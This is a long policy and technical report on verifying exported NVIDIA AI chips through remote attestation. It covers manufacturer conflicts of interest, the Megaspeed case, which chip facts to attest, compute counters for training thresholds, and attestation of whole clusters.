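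An error that favors a dishonest owner can last much longer than one that hurts an honest owner, which is usually discovered because the owner complains. NVIDIA's customers, for example, had good reason to report that Hopper GPUs with repaired memory channels were failing. A dishonest owner won't report an error that helps them, and the manufacturer may not want to look for it.

Taking one power away from the manufacturer may achieve little if the manufacturer keeps a related one. For example, an independent verifier that uses NVIDIA's reference values will still pass a special build if NVIDIA has signed both the build and a matching manifest.

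Copied keys are the hardest problem to detect. A copy could survive outside the chip if a factory machine generates each identity key and then writes it into the chip's fuses, but not if the chip generates the key itself and releases only the public half. A regulator should ask NVIDIA which method it uses, because anyone with copies of the private keys could sign attestations for all 1,000 exported H100s, even if the regulator had listed the chips' public keys.

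### The CENSUS study of H100s on Google Cloud

CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) examined how much a customer can check without relying on the vendors. CENSUS, a security company in Athens, used early-access machines on Google Cloud that combined Intel processors with H100s. Intel's service for checking both devices together did not yet work there, so CENSUS linked the two checks itself:

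1. The client sends a nonce to the protected virtual machine.
2. The virtual machine creates a certificate, and the Intel platform signs a report that contains the nonce and a hash of the certificate.
3. The client checks Intel's signature, the nonce and the measurements, and confirms that the hash matches the certificate.
4. The client uses that certificate to open an encrypted connection to the same virtual machine, which then requests a report from the GPU.
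5. NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service checks the GPU's report, and the client compares the result with its own policy.

Attestation worked for both devices. In the fourth step, the virtual machine chose the GPU's nonce, which is reasonable for a customer who has just verified the virtual machine, but a regulator should send its own nonce.

CENSUS had less success finding out what all the measurements represented. Using public source code, it could rebuild the Intel program that signs the processor's reports, and the hash matched. It could not do the same for Intel's TDX module, which isolates the virtual machine, because Intel offered no way to reproduce it. The field that should identify the module's signer was also empty, which Intel said was normal when Intel was the signer. Google provided a tool for checking the virtual machine's startup firmware but did not provide the firmware's source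 code. For both the module and the firmware, the customer could confirm that the machine had started the vendor's approved file, but not what the file did.

CENSUS also found that Intel can derive the private key that certifies a processor's attestation key. Intel could therefore alter a report and sign it again, and the certificate chain would still be valid. CENSUS considers this unlikely, and there is no sign that Intel has done it, but a customer would have trouble detecting it. CENSUS advises customers to check the measurements themselves, which protects them against a careless verification service but not against a forged report that contains the expected values.

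The finding shows that a manufacturer may keep the ability to derive a chip's key, even in a product whose main purpose is to let customers avoid trusting others. It applies to Intel's processors and does not show that NVIDIA can derive a GPU's key.

A customer who uses Intel's verification service should compare the token it returns with the original report. CENSUS warns that a customer who doesn't is relying on the service instead of the hardware. In its own tests, CENSUS found a bug that illustrated this danger, and reported it to Intel. An independent check is as useful against mistakes like this one as against fraud.

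### A second company is not always a second opinion

By default, Intel's service leaves the check of NVIDIA's GPUs to NVIDIA, so it is not an independent verifier of them. According to Intel, its service then checks the certificate on NVIDIA's token and copies the GPU claims into a token of its own. For the GPU, Intel's signature on the combined token therefore shows only that NVIDIA returned this result, not that Intel examined the device. Intel describes itself and NVIDIA as two independent verifiers, but each checks a different device.

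Of the five powers, Intel's optional local verifier removes only the running of the verifier, because it still depends on NVIDIA's data.

NVIDIA can also affect how well Intel's default service works. Intel says requests made without an access key from NVIDIA may be slowed or interrupted. Each request can cover at most eight GPUs, so checking 1,000 exported chips would take at least 125 requests. A regulator would need either a contract that guaranteed service or its own verifier.

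### Why the manufacturer might be the right choice

NVIDIA has much of the information a verification program needs. It knows which keys are genuine, which firmware it has released and which repairs change a GPU's measurements. Its sales records can link a chip to its first buyer. A regulator would have to get all this from NVIDIA and hire people who understand it, which would strain BIS's limited resources.

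The Chip Security Act would give companies primary responsibility for verifying their chips' locations and let them choose how, according to Dorsey, though the Commerce Department could require further mechanisms. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund sees company control as a safeguard and contrasts the bill with the Clipper Chip, a classified US government program for reading private communications. It says that under the bill, companies would notify the government only after confirming a diversion. Foreign customers may well find this easier to accept than direct reporting to Washington.

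NVIDIA also has a reputation to protect. Its confidential-computing customers buy GPUs partly because they believe the signed reports, and proof that NVIDIA had forged even one could cost it business everywhere. This is a good reason to expect NVIDIA not to forge reports, but a weaker reason to expect it to investigate every profitable customer thoroughly.

### The conflict of interest

NVIDIA profits from sales that a check might stop. Suppose that ignoring signs of diversion would bring the company a further profit of G. If the truth comes out, which happens with probability q, the company loses L in fines and lost business. Silence pays when

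G > q × L

If G is $1 billion and q is 10%, the loss would have to exceed $10 billion for reporting to be more profitable. If an outside verifier raised q to 50%, a loss of just over $2 billion would be enough. These figures are invented, but they show why outside checks can make the same penalty more effective.

Without falsifying anything, the manufacturer could check a customer less often, accept a poor explanation or keep an inquiry open. If companies must report only confirmed diversions, they also decide when a suspicion counts as confirmed.

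The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought large numbers of NVIDIA's chips, has made this conflict a public issue. In a joint statement of November 16, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said that Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 for potential export violations. In May 2025, Commerce asked NVIDIA for records of direct and indirect sales to the company. NVIDIA put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June, and BIS agents inspected the company with Singaporean police that month. The Justice Department has since taken the lead in a criminal investigation. The statement announced no charges against Megaspeed.

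Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says that reviews by BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and NVIDIA found "no evidence of any violations" (China Money Network, *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny*, 2026). NVIDIA has called the diversion claims "debunked." Its chief executive told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3 that the company had complied with export controls (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026).

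IANS's *Nvidia halted Megaspeed sales after chip checks* (2026) reported Huang's account that NVIDIA staff visited Megaspeed's data centers in Malaysia and found nothing to support the claims, though some equipment was still in boxes. He said an NVIDIA lawyer halted shipments after learning that Megaspeed appeared unwilling to let the staff inspect some of the boxes. When a senator asked when NVIDIA had told the Commerce Department about the halt, Huang did not know the details.

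NVIDIA stopped selling to a large customer without proof of a violation, but only a month after investigators asked for its records. The published timeline is consistent with both the case for self-policing and the case against it. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the committee's chairman asks whether such companies can be trusted "without perpetual oversight."

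NVIDIA's decision may not have ended Megaspeed's supply either. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) cites reports that Megaspeed continued to receive chips from other NVIDIA customers. McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, concludes that the hearings illustrated the risks of leaving export enforcement to private companies. The hearings also failed to establish how many chips Megaspeed had received.

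Attestation could help to answer that last question, but only for chips that are installed and switched on. Megaspeed has hired a US law firm to make a complete inventory of its GPUs (Cheong, 2026). Skeptics may doubt an inventory made by a firm that Megaspeed pays. It would be much stronger evidence if each GPU signed a nonce from BIS, and BIS compared the keys with the manufacturer's records of every chip sold to Megaspeed or its suppliers.

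### How the same chip looks from abroad

American critics worry that NVIDIA will side with its customers against the US government, while a foreign government may worry that it will do the reverse.

On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, an AI chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator pointed to calls by US lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. It published no technical evidence, and NVIDIA denied that its chips contained backdoors. The timing was unsurprising because the White House's AI Action Plan had boosted the Chip Security Act that month, as Transformer notes.

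NVIDIA later repeated the denial when it introduced its fleet-monitoring software, saying "There is no kill switch" (Mujtaba, *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location To Tackle Trafficking & Smuggling*). That may be true, but a Chinese engineer cannot confirm it without access to the chip's design and firmware source code. NVIDIA must also obey US law, so even if its promise is sincere, a future government might order the company to break it. Customers choose whether to install the monitoring software, but NVIDIA's portal stores the data.

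If the United States and China agreed by treaty to limit the number of AI chips in use, and NVIDIA's reports were the evidence for American compliance, China would have to consider whether Washington could order NVIDIA to certify false reports. NVIDIA would also know how many chips it had made, while China would see only the keys on the declared list. If 2,000 additional chips went to an undisclosed site, they would receive no attestation requests, and every signature from the declared chips would still be valid. The United States would have the same doubts about reports from Huawei's chips.

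### What each remedy takes away

| Remedy | Power it removes or limits | What the manufacturer could still do | Use on H100s already abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent verifier | Running the verifier | Supply false certificates, firmware or reference values | Yes |
| Second key enrolled by the regulator | Certifying identity keys | Sign firmware that misuses the second key | Only after a recall or inspection, if the hardware allows it |
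| Signatures by several parties | Publishing reference values and revocations, and on new chips signing firmware | Keep copies of identity keys | For reference values and revocations |
| Identification without a vendor key | Certifying identity keys | Sign firmware that reports false measurements | Possibly, after an inspector registers each chip |

To avoid conflicts of interest, *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the servers that time chips' responses and report the chips' locations. CSET would let BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party keep the records of each chip's intended location. Independent verification also makes sense for firmware checks, provided that the verifier receives the original evidence and not just NVIDIA's token.

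The verifier also needs some financial independence from the manufacturer. If NVIDIA chose and paid the verifier, a strict one might lose the contract. BIS could instead assign verifiers and charge exporters a fee. It could also test verifiers by mixing defective reports with genuine ones. A verifier that missed 5% of defects would have about a 5% chance of catching every one of 60 defective reports, since 0.95^60 ≈ 0.046.

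**A second key.** A list of the chips' existing keys prevents NVIDIA from inventing chips later, but it doesn't help if NVIDIA kept copies of the keys. The regulator could instead add a key that did not exist when the chip left the factory:

1. Before export, a protected processor in the chip generates a new key pair.
2. The regulator sends a nonce, and the chip signs it with both the old key and the new one.
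3. The regulator records both public keys and issues its own certificate for the new one.
4. After export, the regulator accepts a report only if it carries both signatures.

If attestation also required a second, newly generated key, NVIDIA could not impersonate the chip using only a copy of the factory key. But NVIDIA's firmware would probably control the processor that generated the second key, and malicious firmware could generate a predictable key or leak it. A laboratory would therefore have to review that code first. Alternatively, the second key could be stored in a security chip from a different company, much as Apple's private cloud uses roots of trust from independent vendors. The security chip would need a secure physical connection to the GPU, or its signature would prove only that the security chip was present.

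A foreign customer may not want a key that belongs to a US regulator. The customer would need evidence that the key can only sign reports, not unlock data or disable the chip. Under a treaty, each side could enroll its own key.

A release could require signatures from any k of n parties. However, k dishonest parties could then approve a bad release, and n − k + 1 could block a good one. Suppose the parties are NVIDIA, a US regulator and a Chinese regulator. If two signatures are enough, NVIDIA and the US regulator could approve a release without China's consent, which is what China would fear. If all three must sign, China would have a veto, but it could also block an urgent security patch. Requiring two signatures from NVIDIA, BIS and a laboratory may be enough for export controls, but not for a treaty.

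A verifier can require several signatures on reference values without any change to the chips. Requiring them before firmware starts would probably take new startup code in the hardware, since the H100 checks only for NVIDIA's approval. Revocation needs a different rule. If every party had to agree to revoke a key, one of them could protect a stolen key, but if any party could revoke alone, it could make a whole country's chips fail attestation. A better rule would let any party flag a key but require an inspection before the chip lost its approval.

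Researchers have tested timing fingerprints on 24 H200s. These fingerprints would let a regulator recognize a chip without a certificate from NVIDIA. However, they don't show which firmware the chip is running, and NVIDIA knows better than anyone how to imitate them.

None of these remedies prevents NVIDIA from signing dishonest firmware for the H100s already in use. This seems tolerable for export controls, because NVIDIA's staff would have to commit fraud to help a smuggler that way, with little to gain from any one customer. An independent verifier and a list of keys would deal with the more likely problem, a manufacturer that doesn't check carefully enough. A treaty partner has to plan for a government that orders the fraud and keeps it secret, so the partner would also need control over the firmware.

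## Which facts about a chip are worth attesting

Even a regulator that trusts the manufacturer and the verifier has to decide what the 1,000 exported H100s should report. NVIDIA's result tokens follow a general standard. *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)*, by Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues, describes such a token as a set of claims about a device's state and characteristics. According to a draft of that standard, IETF's *EAT* (2024), no single set of claims can suit every use. Whoever writes the rule therefore has to choose which claims to require.

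### The candidates

The third column of this table describes current NVIDIA GPUs.

| Fact | Question it answers | Where the information comes from | How it could mislead | What it reveals about the owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unique identity | Is this one of the exported chips? | The GPU signs with its own key | Someone may have copied the key | Which chips it has |
| Firmware version | Does the chip run approved firmware? | The GPU measures it | Approved firmware can have unknown flaws | How quickly it installs updates |
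| Secure-boot and debug status | Can the regulator rely on the rest of the report? | The result token; NVIDIA does not say which measurements support it | Physical tampering may leave it unchanged | Almost nothing |
| Confidential-computing mode | Does the hardware hide the work from the operator? | Host software; the token has no separate field | It can change at the next reset | Whether it handles sensitive work |
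| Clock and power limits | Has a chip with a speed cap stayed under it? | Host software | The owner can change them between checks | Its power and cooling budget |
| Memory configuration | Is this the model that the license names? | Host software, though some repairs also change the measurements | Repairs and reserved memory change the usable amount | Its repair history |
| Link status and peers | Which chips work together? | An optional token field lists links to switches | Chips can also communicate by other routes | The design of its cluster |
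| Location | Is the chip in a permitted country? | A landmark server times the reply | A slow network makes the chip look farther away | Where its data centers are |
| Operation counters | How much computing has the chip done? | Host software reads counters in the GPU | The host can reset or alter them | The scale of its business |
| Utilization | Is the chip busy? | Host software | One small program can produce a reading of 100% | When its business is busy or slow |

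The source of the information matters most, because the owner's software can alter what the host computer reports, such as the power readings in Fleet Intelligence, but not what the GPU itself measures and signs. A signature from the host would show which computer sent a reading, but the reading could still be false.

### Three tests for including a fact

A fact is worth attesting if it bears on a rule, is hard to fake, and will mean the same thing on later chips. Firmware version meets all three criteria, and it stays meaningful on later chips because the manufacturer can publish new reference values for each generation. Temperature is not worth attesting, since no export license or treaty is likely to depend on it. Utilization is too easy to fake.

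Attested facts should also be measurable across different chips. NVIDIA's *Profiling*, a guide to its GPUs' activity metrics, warns users not to assume that a metric on one generation exists on another. For example, the older V100 cannot record general activity and matrix calculations at the same time, but the T4 can. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* likewise advises against fitting oversight too closely to today's most common chips, because Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and others are designing their own.

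A count of operations is ambiguous unless it specifies the number format. An H100, for example, can perform about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit integers as on 16-bit numbers. A counter should therefore keep a separate total for each format, so that a regulator can convert the totals as the rule requires.

### Configuration and activity

A chip's configuration rarely changes. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that the hardware prevents changes to the GPU's firmware from the time it loads until the next reset. According to Gu and colleagues, a change to the confidential-computing mode also takes effect only at a reset. A measurement made at startup therefore stays accurate until the chip resets. Most settings also have only a few acceptable values, so the verifier can compare a hash with a short list.

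A chip's activity changes constantly, so no reference value exists for something like the number of operations it performed in October. The chip would have to sign the actual number, because a hash of it would be useless to a regulator who didn't already know the number.

Clock and power limits are settings, but an owner can raise them while the chip is running and lower them before the next check. To enforce a speed cap, the regulator would need to know the highest limit set since the last report as well as the current one.

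### Performance counters as evidence

Most activity figures come from the GPU's debugging counters. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) points out that someone with full control of the host can reset, forge or suppress these counters, and that the H100 has no sealed log of its activity.

Untampered readings can also mislead. GPU utilization usually means the percentage of time in which at least one program was running on the GPU, as Omnia's *DCGM Metrics* defines it. A program that kept one of an H200's 132 processing units busy all day would show 100% utilization while using less than 1% of the chip. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* reports that leftovers from earlier programs made a GPU show 100% utilization while it worked more slowly than normal, until the machine was restarted.

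Tensor activity is a better guide. This is the fraction of clock cycles in which the GPU's matrix-multiplication circuits were busy. Monfared and colleagues cite analyses in which matrix multiplication accounts for more than 90% of the arithmetic in large language models. A reading of 20% could mean that a fifth of the processing units were busy all the time, or that all of them were busy a fifth of the time. For a total this makes no difference, because the number of operations is the same:

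operations per second = tensor activity × operations per second at full activity

In NVIDIA's example, an A100 at about 93% tensor activity performed about 2.53 × 10^14 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which implies about 2.7 × 10^14 at full activity. Converting activity to operations per second would require a different factor for another chip, clock speed or number format.

NVIDIA's monitoring software also leaves gaps. It averages readings over one second by default and a tenth of a second at minimum. If the GPU can't record all the requested metrics at once, the software samples them in turn. Engineers may need to pause monitoring to use another tool, which leaves blank values for every GPU on the server. An owner could also pause monitoring to hide work and claim that another tool required it.

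*Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* (Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes another NVIDIA interface, whose metrics come from counters that accumulate continuously. It therefore misses no bursts of work, although users cannot read the raw values. This suggests that the chip already contains part of a usable meter. The main missing part is a protected path from the counter to the signing key.

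Confidential computing makes activity harder to record. Its full mode turns off the performance counters because they could reveal what the device is doing, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur. A separate developer mode makes them available. NVIDIA could probably sign a monthly total from the counters without giving up much of the protection, because it would reveal far less than ten readings a second.

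Monfared and colleagues propose probes that don't rely on the counters or the GPU's firmware. A verifier sends the GPU a fresh puzzle, such as multiplying two large random matrices, and times the answer. A GPU busy with other work should answer late. The owner could pause that work whenever a puzzle arrived, so a prompt answer mainly shows that the GPU was available at that moment. Frequent, demanding puzzles would leave less time for hidden work but would use a lot of electricity. Monfared and colleagues present the results as indications of use, not proof.

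### What a trusted counter would add

Suppose each exported H100 had a counter that the owner could not alter. At about 10^15 operations per second and 40% utilization (here the share of peak speed actually achieved), one chip performs

10^15 × 0.40 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10^19 operations a day

A training run of 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in a 2023 US executive order that has since been revoked, therefore takes about 2.9 million chip-days. The EU AI Act presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations have high-impact capabilities, and it places additional duties on their developers. Ansari notes that these rules rely on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical check.

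| Chips at 40% utilization | Time to reach 10^25 | Time to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 289 days | 7.9 years |
| 10,000 | 29 days | 289 days |
| 100,000 | 2.9 days | 29 days |

A regulator who knows the number and type of chips can estimate the most computation they could perform. If 1,000 H100s ran at full speed for a year, they would perform about 3.2 × 10^25 operations, which is enough to pass the European threshold but not the US one. A trusted counter would replace this maximum with the actual figure. If the chips' combined total for the year were 3 × 10^24, they could not have passed the European threshold during that year, whatever the owner had used them for.

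The regulator would get the total by requesting a signed reading at the start and end of the year and subtracting the first from the second. The counter must never run backwards, and it must keep its value when the power is off. At this rate, a 64-bit counter would overflow in about 13 hours, but the 96 bits that Petrie and Aarne allow for each chip's count are more than enough.

Ansari compares three designs:

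- Adapting the existing counters would be cheapest but offers the weakest protection against a hostile owner. Ansari would use it for domestic rules, where cloud companies cooperate.
- Thousands of small metering circuits could be part of the chip itself. At 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 of them would take up 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors.
- A guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure could do the counting. Ansari recommends this for international agreements.

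Ansari also cites a review that found no working prototype of on-chip metering, so none of this would help with the H100s already abroad.

### What a total cannot show

The total does not show whether the chips were training a model. Petrie and Aarne describe a developer who claims that 80% of a data center's computing goes to inference (running finished models for users) and 20% to training, when all of it goes to one large training run. At 40% utilization, the counters on the 1,000 H100s would record about 1.3 × 10^25 operations in a year whether or not the claim were true. Under the claimed split, training would account for only 2.5 × 10^24 of those operations, well below the European threshold, but a single training run that used all of them would exceed it.

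Patterns of activity can help distinguish AI training from other work. Ansari reports that classifiers using signals such as power use and network traffic identified training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. But if only 5% of jobs were training, and a classifier was right 95% of the time about both kinds of job, half of the jobs it flagged would not be training. Nobody has systematically tested such classifiers against owners who disguise their work, for example by adding irrelevant calculations.

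The total also doesn't show whose work it was. A cloud company might rent the 1,000 chips to 50 customers, and the counters would add all their work together. One customer could also divide a training run among several cloud companies, so that each company's share looked small. A regulator would need customer and billing records to connect the parts of the run.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes a more informative record, in which each intermediate result has a "receipt" for the computing used to produce it. The receipts would trace back to the start of training, so a regulator could find the total computing used to train a particular model.

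The receipts have to avoid counting work twice. Suppose chip A performs 5 units of work and sends its result to chips B and C. Each adds 2 units and passes its result to chip D. If D added the two totals it received, it would count A's work twice and get 14, although the chips had performed only 9 units. Each receipt must therefore list every contributing chip separately. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a list of a million sources would take about 30 megabytes.

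A developer could still disguise the results of an earlier training run as new data. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor inspect outside data, or that the hardware accept it only after a delay. With a limit of 10^26 operations per run and a delay of three months, they calculate that reaching 10^27 operations in successive runs would take at least 30 months. All this requires extra hardware on the chip's data path and still measures only the amount of computation. Ansari notes that a developer can transfer abilities from a large model to a smaller one whose own training stays below the threshold.

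### A minimal set or a wider one

The minimal set would be identity, firmware version and debug status. A supported GPU can already provide this evidence, and it reveals little about the owner's business, which should make foreign customers more willing to accept it. *RATS Privacy Framework* (2026), a draft on privacy in remote attestation, raises the possibility that a malicious verifier could use attestation coercively to extract sensitive data. Limiting the facts a chip can report would limit what such a verifier could extract.

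A short list should also cause fewer false alarms. Suppose the check of each fact independently fails one compliant chip in 1,000. Each time the 1,000 exported chips were checked, about three would fail if the list had three facts, and about ten would fail if it had all ten facts in the table.

Supporters of attesting more facts can reply that an owner could pass every minimal check while training a prohibited model on properly licensed chips. New hardware also takes years to design and deploy, so a government that waits until it needs a trusted counter will have to do without one in the meantime. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* argues for preparing tools in advance so that governments can later choose whether to use them.

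| Rule | Is the minimal set enough? | What else the regulator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Replace firmware with known flaws | Yes | A current list of approved versions |
| Keep exported chips in the licensed country | Partly | Timed replies to show location |
| Limit the number of chips at a site | Partly | Location, and inspections for undeclared chips |
| Report training above 10^25 operations | No, unless the site has too few chips to reach it | A trusted counter, and evidence of what the work was |
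| Keep restricted customers from using chips remotely | No | Customer records, even with the wider set |

The minimal set is the better choice for export controls on today's chips. A wider set with activity figures would add little, because those figures are currently unsigned and a smuggler could falsify them. A treaty that limits training needs the wider set and has to wait for hardware that can support it.

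Future chips could support both export controls and treaties. The token standard lets the parties define a profile, which specifies the claims for a particular use. An export profile could contain three facts, and a treaty profile could add a signed total of operations, perhaps in a form that hides the exact number. Owners may still worry that a government will demand the total once the chip can supply it. They would have more reason to accept a built-in counter if its firmware were open to inspection and the chip signed a total only with their consent. An owner who refused would have to answer to the regulator under the license or treaty.

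## Attesting whole clusters and their connections

A treaty that limits training would have to deal with clusters, which are groups of chips with fast enough connections to work on one job. Suppose each of the 1,000 exported H100s returns a valid report. The reports would look the same whether the chips were in 125 separate servers of eight GPUs each or in one cluster that could train a much larger model. They also would not reveal another 500 chips that the owner had connected to the cluster but never declared. And if the verifier collected the reports one after another over 20 minutes, the owner could rearrange the cables in the meantime, so the reports might never all have been true at once.

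### Eight GPUs and four switches

Most of the available tools work on one server at a time. Intel's service accepts up to eight GPUs per request and returns one overall true-or-false result plus the claims for each GPU. In Intel's sample, the GPUs' claims all contain the same nonce, so the verifier knows that every GPU signed its report after the nonce was created. But the sample doesn't show whether the GPUs are connected to one another.

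The host computer's software also finds the GPUs to be checked. One version of Intel's client returns an error if it finds any unsupported GPU in the server, which would alert a regulator to a gap. However, the owner controls the host and could alter the client to ignore some GPUs.

NVIDIA checks more than this on Hopper servers. Eight Hopper GPUs can share a confidential-computing job in a mode called Protected PCIe. They exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs, through four NVSwitch chips. NVIDIA's *Protected PCIE Verifier* explains that the GPUs would otherwise have to encrypt this traffic, which slows some jobs, so this mode treats the links as trusted and leaves the traffic unencrypted. NVIDIA's *Architecture* describes the check:

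1. The software counts the GPUs and switches in the server and makes sure that each is in the right mode.
2. It collects and checks the GPUs' reports.
3. If the GPUs pass, it collects and checks the switches' reports.
4. It checks that the devices are connected in the expected way.
5. It sets the GPUs to the "ready" state.

In the sample run in NVIDIA's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example*, the eight GPUs receive the same nonce, and the four switches receive a different one after the GPUs pass. A regulator who wants all 12 reports to describe the same moment should send the same nonce to every device.

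The sample output shows "SUCCESS" for the connection check and does not list the connections. NVIDIA does not explain how the check works. An optional field in its result tokens lists a GPU's links to switches, so the software may compare those lists. Users cannot configure the built-in policy, so a regulator who expected a different layout would have to modify the tool.

NVIDIA's Blackwell generation supports confidential computing across up to eight GPUs, with encrypted NVLink traffic between them. This encryption could be better evidence of a connection than a list of ports, because two GPUs can exchange readable data only if they hold matching keys. A regulator should ask NVIDIA whether a GPU's signed report could identify the GPUs it shares keys with.

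### Switches, adapters and the Vera Rubin rack

Larger clusters also depend on switches and network adapters outside the GPU server, and some of these can sign reports too. NVIDIA lists the NVLink 6 switch, three generations of ConnectX network adapter and the BlueField-3, a network card with its own processors.

NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View* describes the signed measurements available from a switch tray, the unit that connects the GPUs in a GB200 rack, a Blackwell system. Five components, including two NVSwitches, sign measurements of their firmware or startup code through SPDM. A TPM signs measurements of the startup software for the tray's operating system. None of the listed measurements identifies the GPUs at the other end of the cables, so a switch tray could pass every check while connecting GPUs that the owner had not declared.

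A management controller, a small computer for administering the tray, collects the five SPDM reports. An outside verifier deals only with this controller or the tray's operating system, and needs a login for either, which the owner would normally issue. If someone requests a report through the operating system without supplying a nonce, the controller generates one itself, so a regulator must insist on using its own. The tray uses SPDM 1.1, but Cremers, Dax and Naska first analyzed version 1.2.1, and their proofs do not automatically apply to an older version.

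NVIDIA designed the Vera Rubin NVL72 rack as one protected system. It contains 72 GPUs and 36 main processors, according to NVIDIA. VentureBeat describes it as the first rack-scale platform with confidential computing across the processors, the GPUs and NVLink, and reports that it encrypts every connection among them. The rack also contains BlueField-4 cards, which are missing from NVIDIA's list of network devices that support attestation. The list may be out of date, but a regulator should check whether the cards support attestation.

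In the summary of their June 2026 talk, Nertney and Gilson named three difficulties that NVIDIA had encountered:

- Implementations across the industry are inconsistent. Even NVIDIA's own GB200 switch tray produces two kinds of report, and the TPM's report is not available through the management controller.
- Standards for attestation policies have gaps. A policy for one GPU can require every check to pass, but this is less practical for a rack. If each check wrongly failed one compliant device in 1,000, at least one of the 108 GPUs and main processors would fail in about 10% of rack checks (1 − 0.999^108). The policy therefore has to define which failures matter.
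- Separate components need binding into one trusted system. Otherwise, an owner could assemble genuine reports from parts of several racks and present them as the report of a single rack.

The talk also covered "out-of-band" attestation, in which requests bypass the host computer's main software. This would help a regulator by removing the owner's driver from the exchange, although the owner would probably still administer whatever replaced it.

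A complete rack report would still describe only one rack. Fourteen such racks hold 1,008 GPUs and can connect over Ethernet or InfiniBand, a fast type of network common in AI clusters. Fourteen valid reports would not show whether the owner had 14 separate systems or one large cluster.

### Collective attestation in device swarms

Researchers have studied how to check large groups of devices, which they call swarms, since at least 2015, though mainly for sensors, factory equipment and robots. In *SEDA*, Asokan, Brasser and colleagues (2015) presented what they believed to be the first attestation scheme for swarms. Its devices check their neighbors and pass the results along a spanning tree, a set of links that connects every device without forming a loop.

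1. Before deployment, a trusted operator gives each device a key and a certificate for its approved software. Neighboring devices exchange certificates and agree on shared secret keys.
2. The verifier sends a nonce to any one device, which becomes the root of the tree.
3. The root contacts its neighbors, they contact theirs, and so on. Each device treats the first device to contact it as its parent and refuses later requests, so nobody counts it twice.
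4. Each parent checks its children's software. It then reports two totals to its own parent, the number of devices below it that passed and the number that took part.
5. The root signs its totals and sends them to the verifier.

Suppose seven devices form a tree with a root, two children and four grandchildren. Each child reports that two out of two devices below it passed. The root adds up these counts, includes the children themselves, and reports six out of six. If one grandchild has altered software, the root reports five out of six. The verifier accepts the result only if both numbers equal the number of devices it expected, not counting the root.

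The tree makes this fast because devices on the same level can work at the same time. With four children per device, 11 levels can hold more than a million devices. In simulations with up to 1,000,000 devices, Asokan and colleagues found that the running time grew logarithmically with the number of devices in a tree, but linearly in a chain.

SEDA's verifier has to trust every device that passes results along. Ambrosin, Conti and colleagues, in *SANA*, removed this requirement in 2016 with signatures that anyone can combine. Most devices in a healthy swarm sign the same statement, that they run approved software, and any device on the route can merge those signatures into one of 32 bytes. Only devices with other software make the result longer:

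size in bytes = 32 + 32 × (number of failing devices) + 20 × (number of different unapproved configurations)

A million healthy devices thus produce a 32-byte result. If 10 of them fail, with two configurations among the 10, the result is 392 bytes and identifies each failing device. In Ambrosin and colleagues' simulation, attesting 1,000,000 devices took 2.5 seconds. Most of that was probably spent on one signature, which took 2.2 seconds on the simplest hardware they tested.

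Newer schemes are similarly fast. *ESAU* (2026) simulated 100,000 devices, using delays measured on a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer. Attestation took 3.2 seconds when each device had two children and 1.7 seconds when it had eight.

### What changes when one owner controls every device

These schemes were designed mainly to deal with malware spreading through an honest operator's network. In the export example, the operator is the party under scrutiny, so several of their assumptions fail.

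| Assumption | Scheme | What goes wrong in the export example |
|---|---|---|
| The operator is honest | Both | The owner could certify altered software as approved |
| Nobody tampers with the hardware of the devices being checked | Both | The owner has physical access to every chip |
| The devices that pass on results are honest | SEDA | A compromised device can lie about all the devices below it |
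| Connections do not change during the check | SEDA | The owner can move cables or change switch settings |
| The verifier knows which devices should be there | Both | The owner may have supplied the list |

A regulator can deal with the first of these problems by certifying the approved firmware itself or leaving that to the manufacturer. Physical tampering is more serious, and its effect depends on the scheme. In a binary SEDA tree of 1,023 devices, each child of the root has 510 devices below it, so an owner who extracted one such child's keys could falsify the results for about half the cluster. In SANA, one extracted key lets the owner falsify the result for only one device.

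*slimIoT* (2018) notes that early swarm schemes considered only software attacks. An exception was a protocol called DARPA (unrelated to the US defense agency). According to an abstract in the archive of CPS-VO, a research community, DARPA assumes that an attacker has to capture a device and disable it for a while, so the other devices watch for absences. This method would work less well in a data center because AI chips often go offline for innocent reasons. At the interruption rate Meta recorded while training Llama 3, a cluster of 1,000 GPUs would be interrupted about every two days.

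Some researchers no longer assume a single trusted verifier. Petzi, Ben Yahya and colleagues point out in *SCRAPS* that a central verifier is a single point of failure and a problem when the parties distrust one another. Their work is relevant to a treaty because each member would want confidence in the result. But sharing the verifier's job does not make the chips harder for their owner to tamper with.

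Swarm schemes also tend to give the verifier less information than a regulator needs. *ERASMUS* (2017) describes a range of possible results, from one yes-or-no answer for the whole swarm to the state of every device and a map of their connections, which a regulator would need to find undeclared connections. SEDA deliberately keeps the layout from the verifier, so that a factory can let a maintenance contractor check its machines without revealing how it arranges them.

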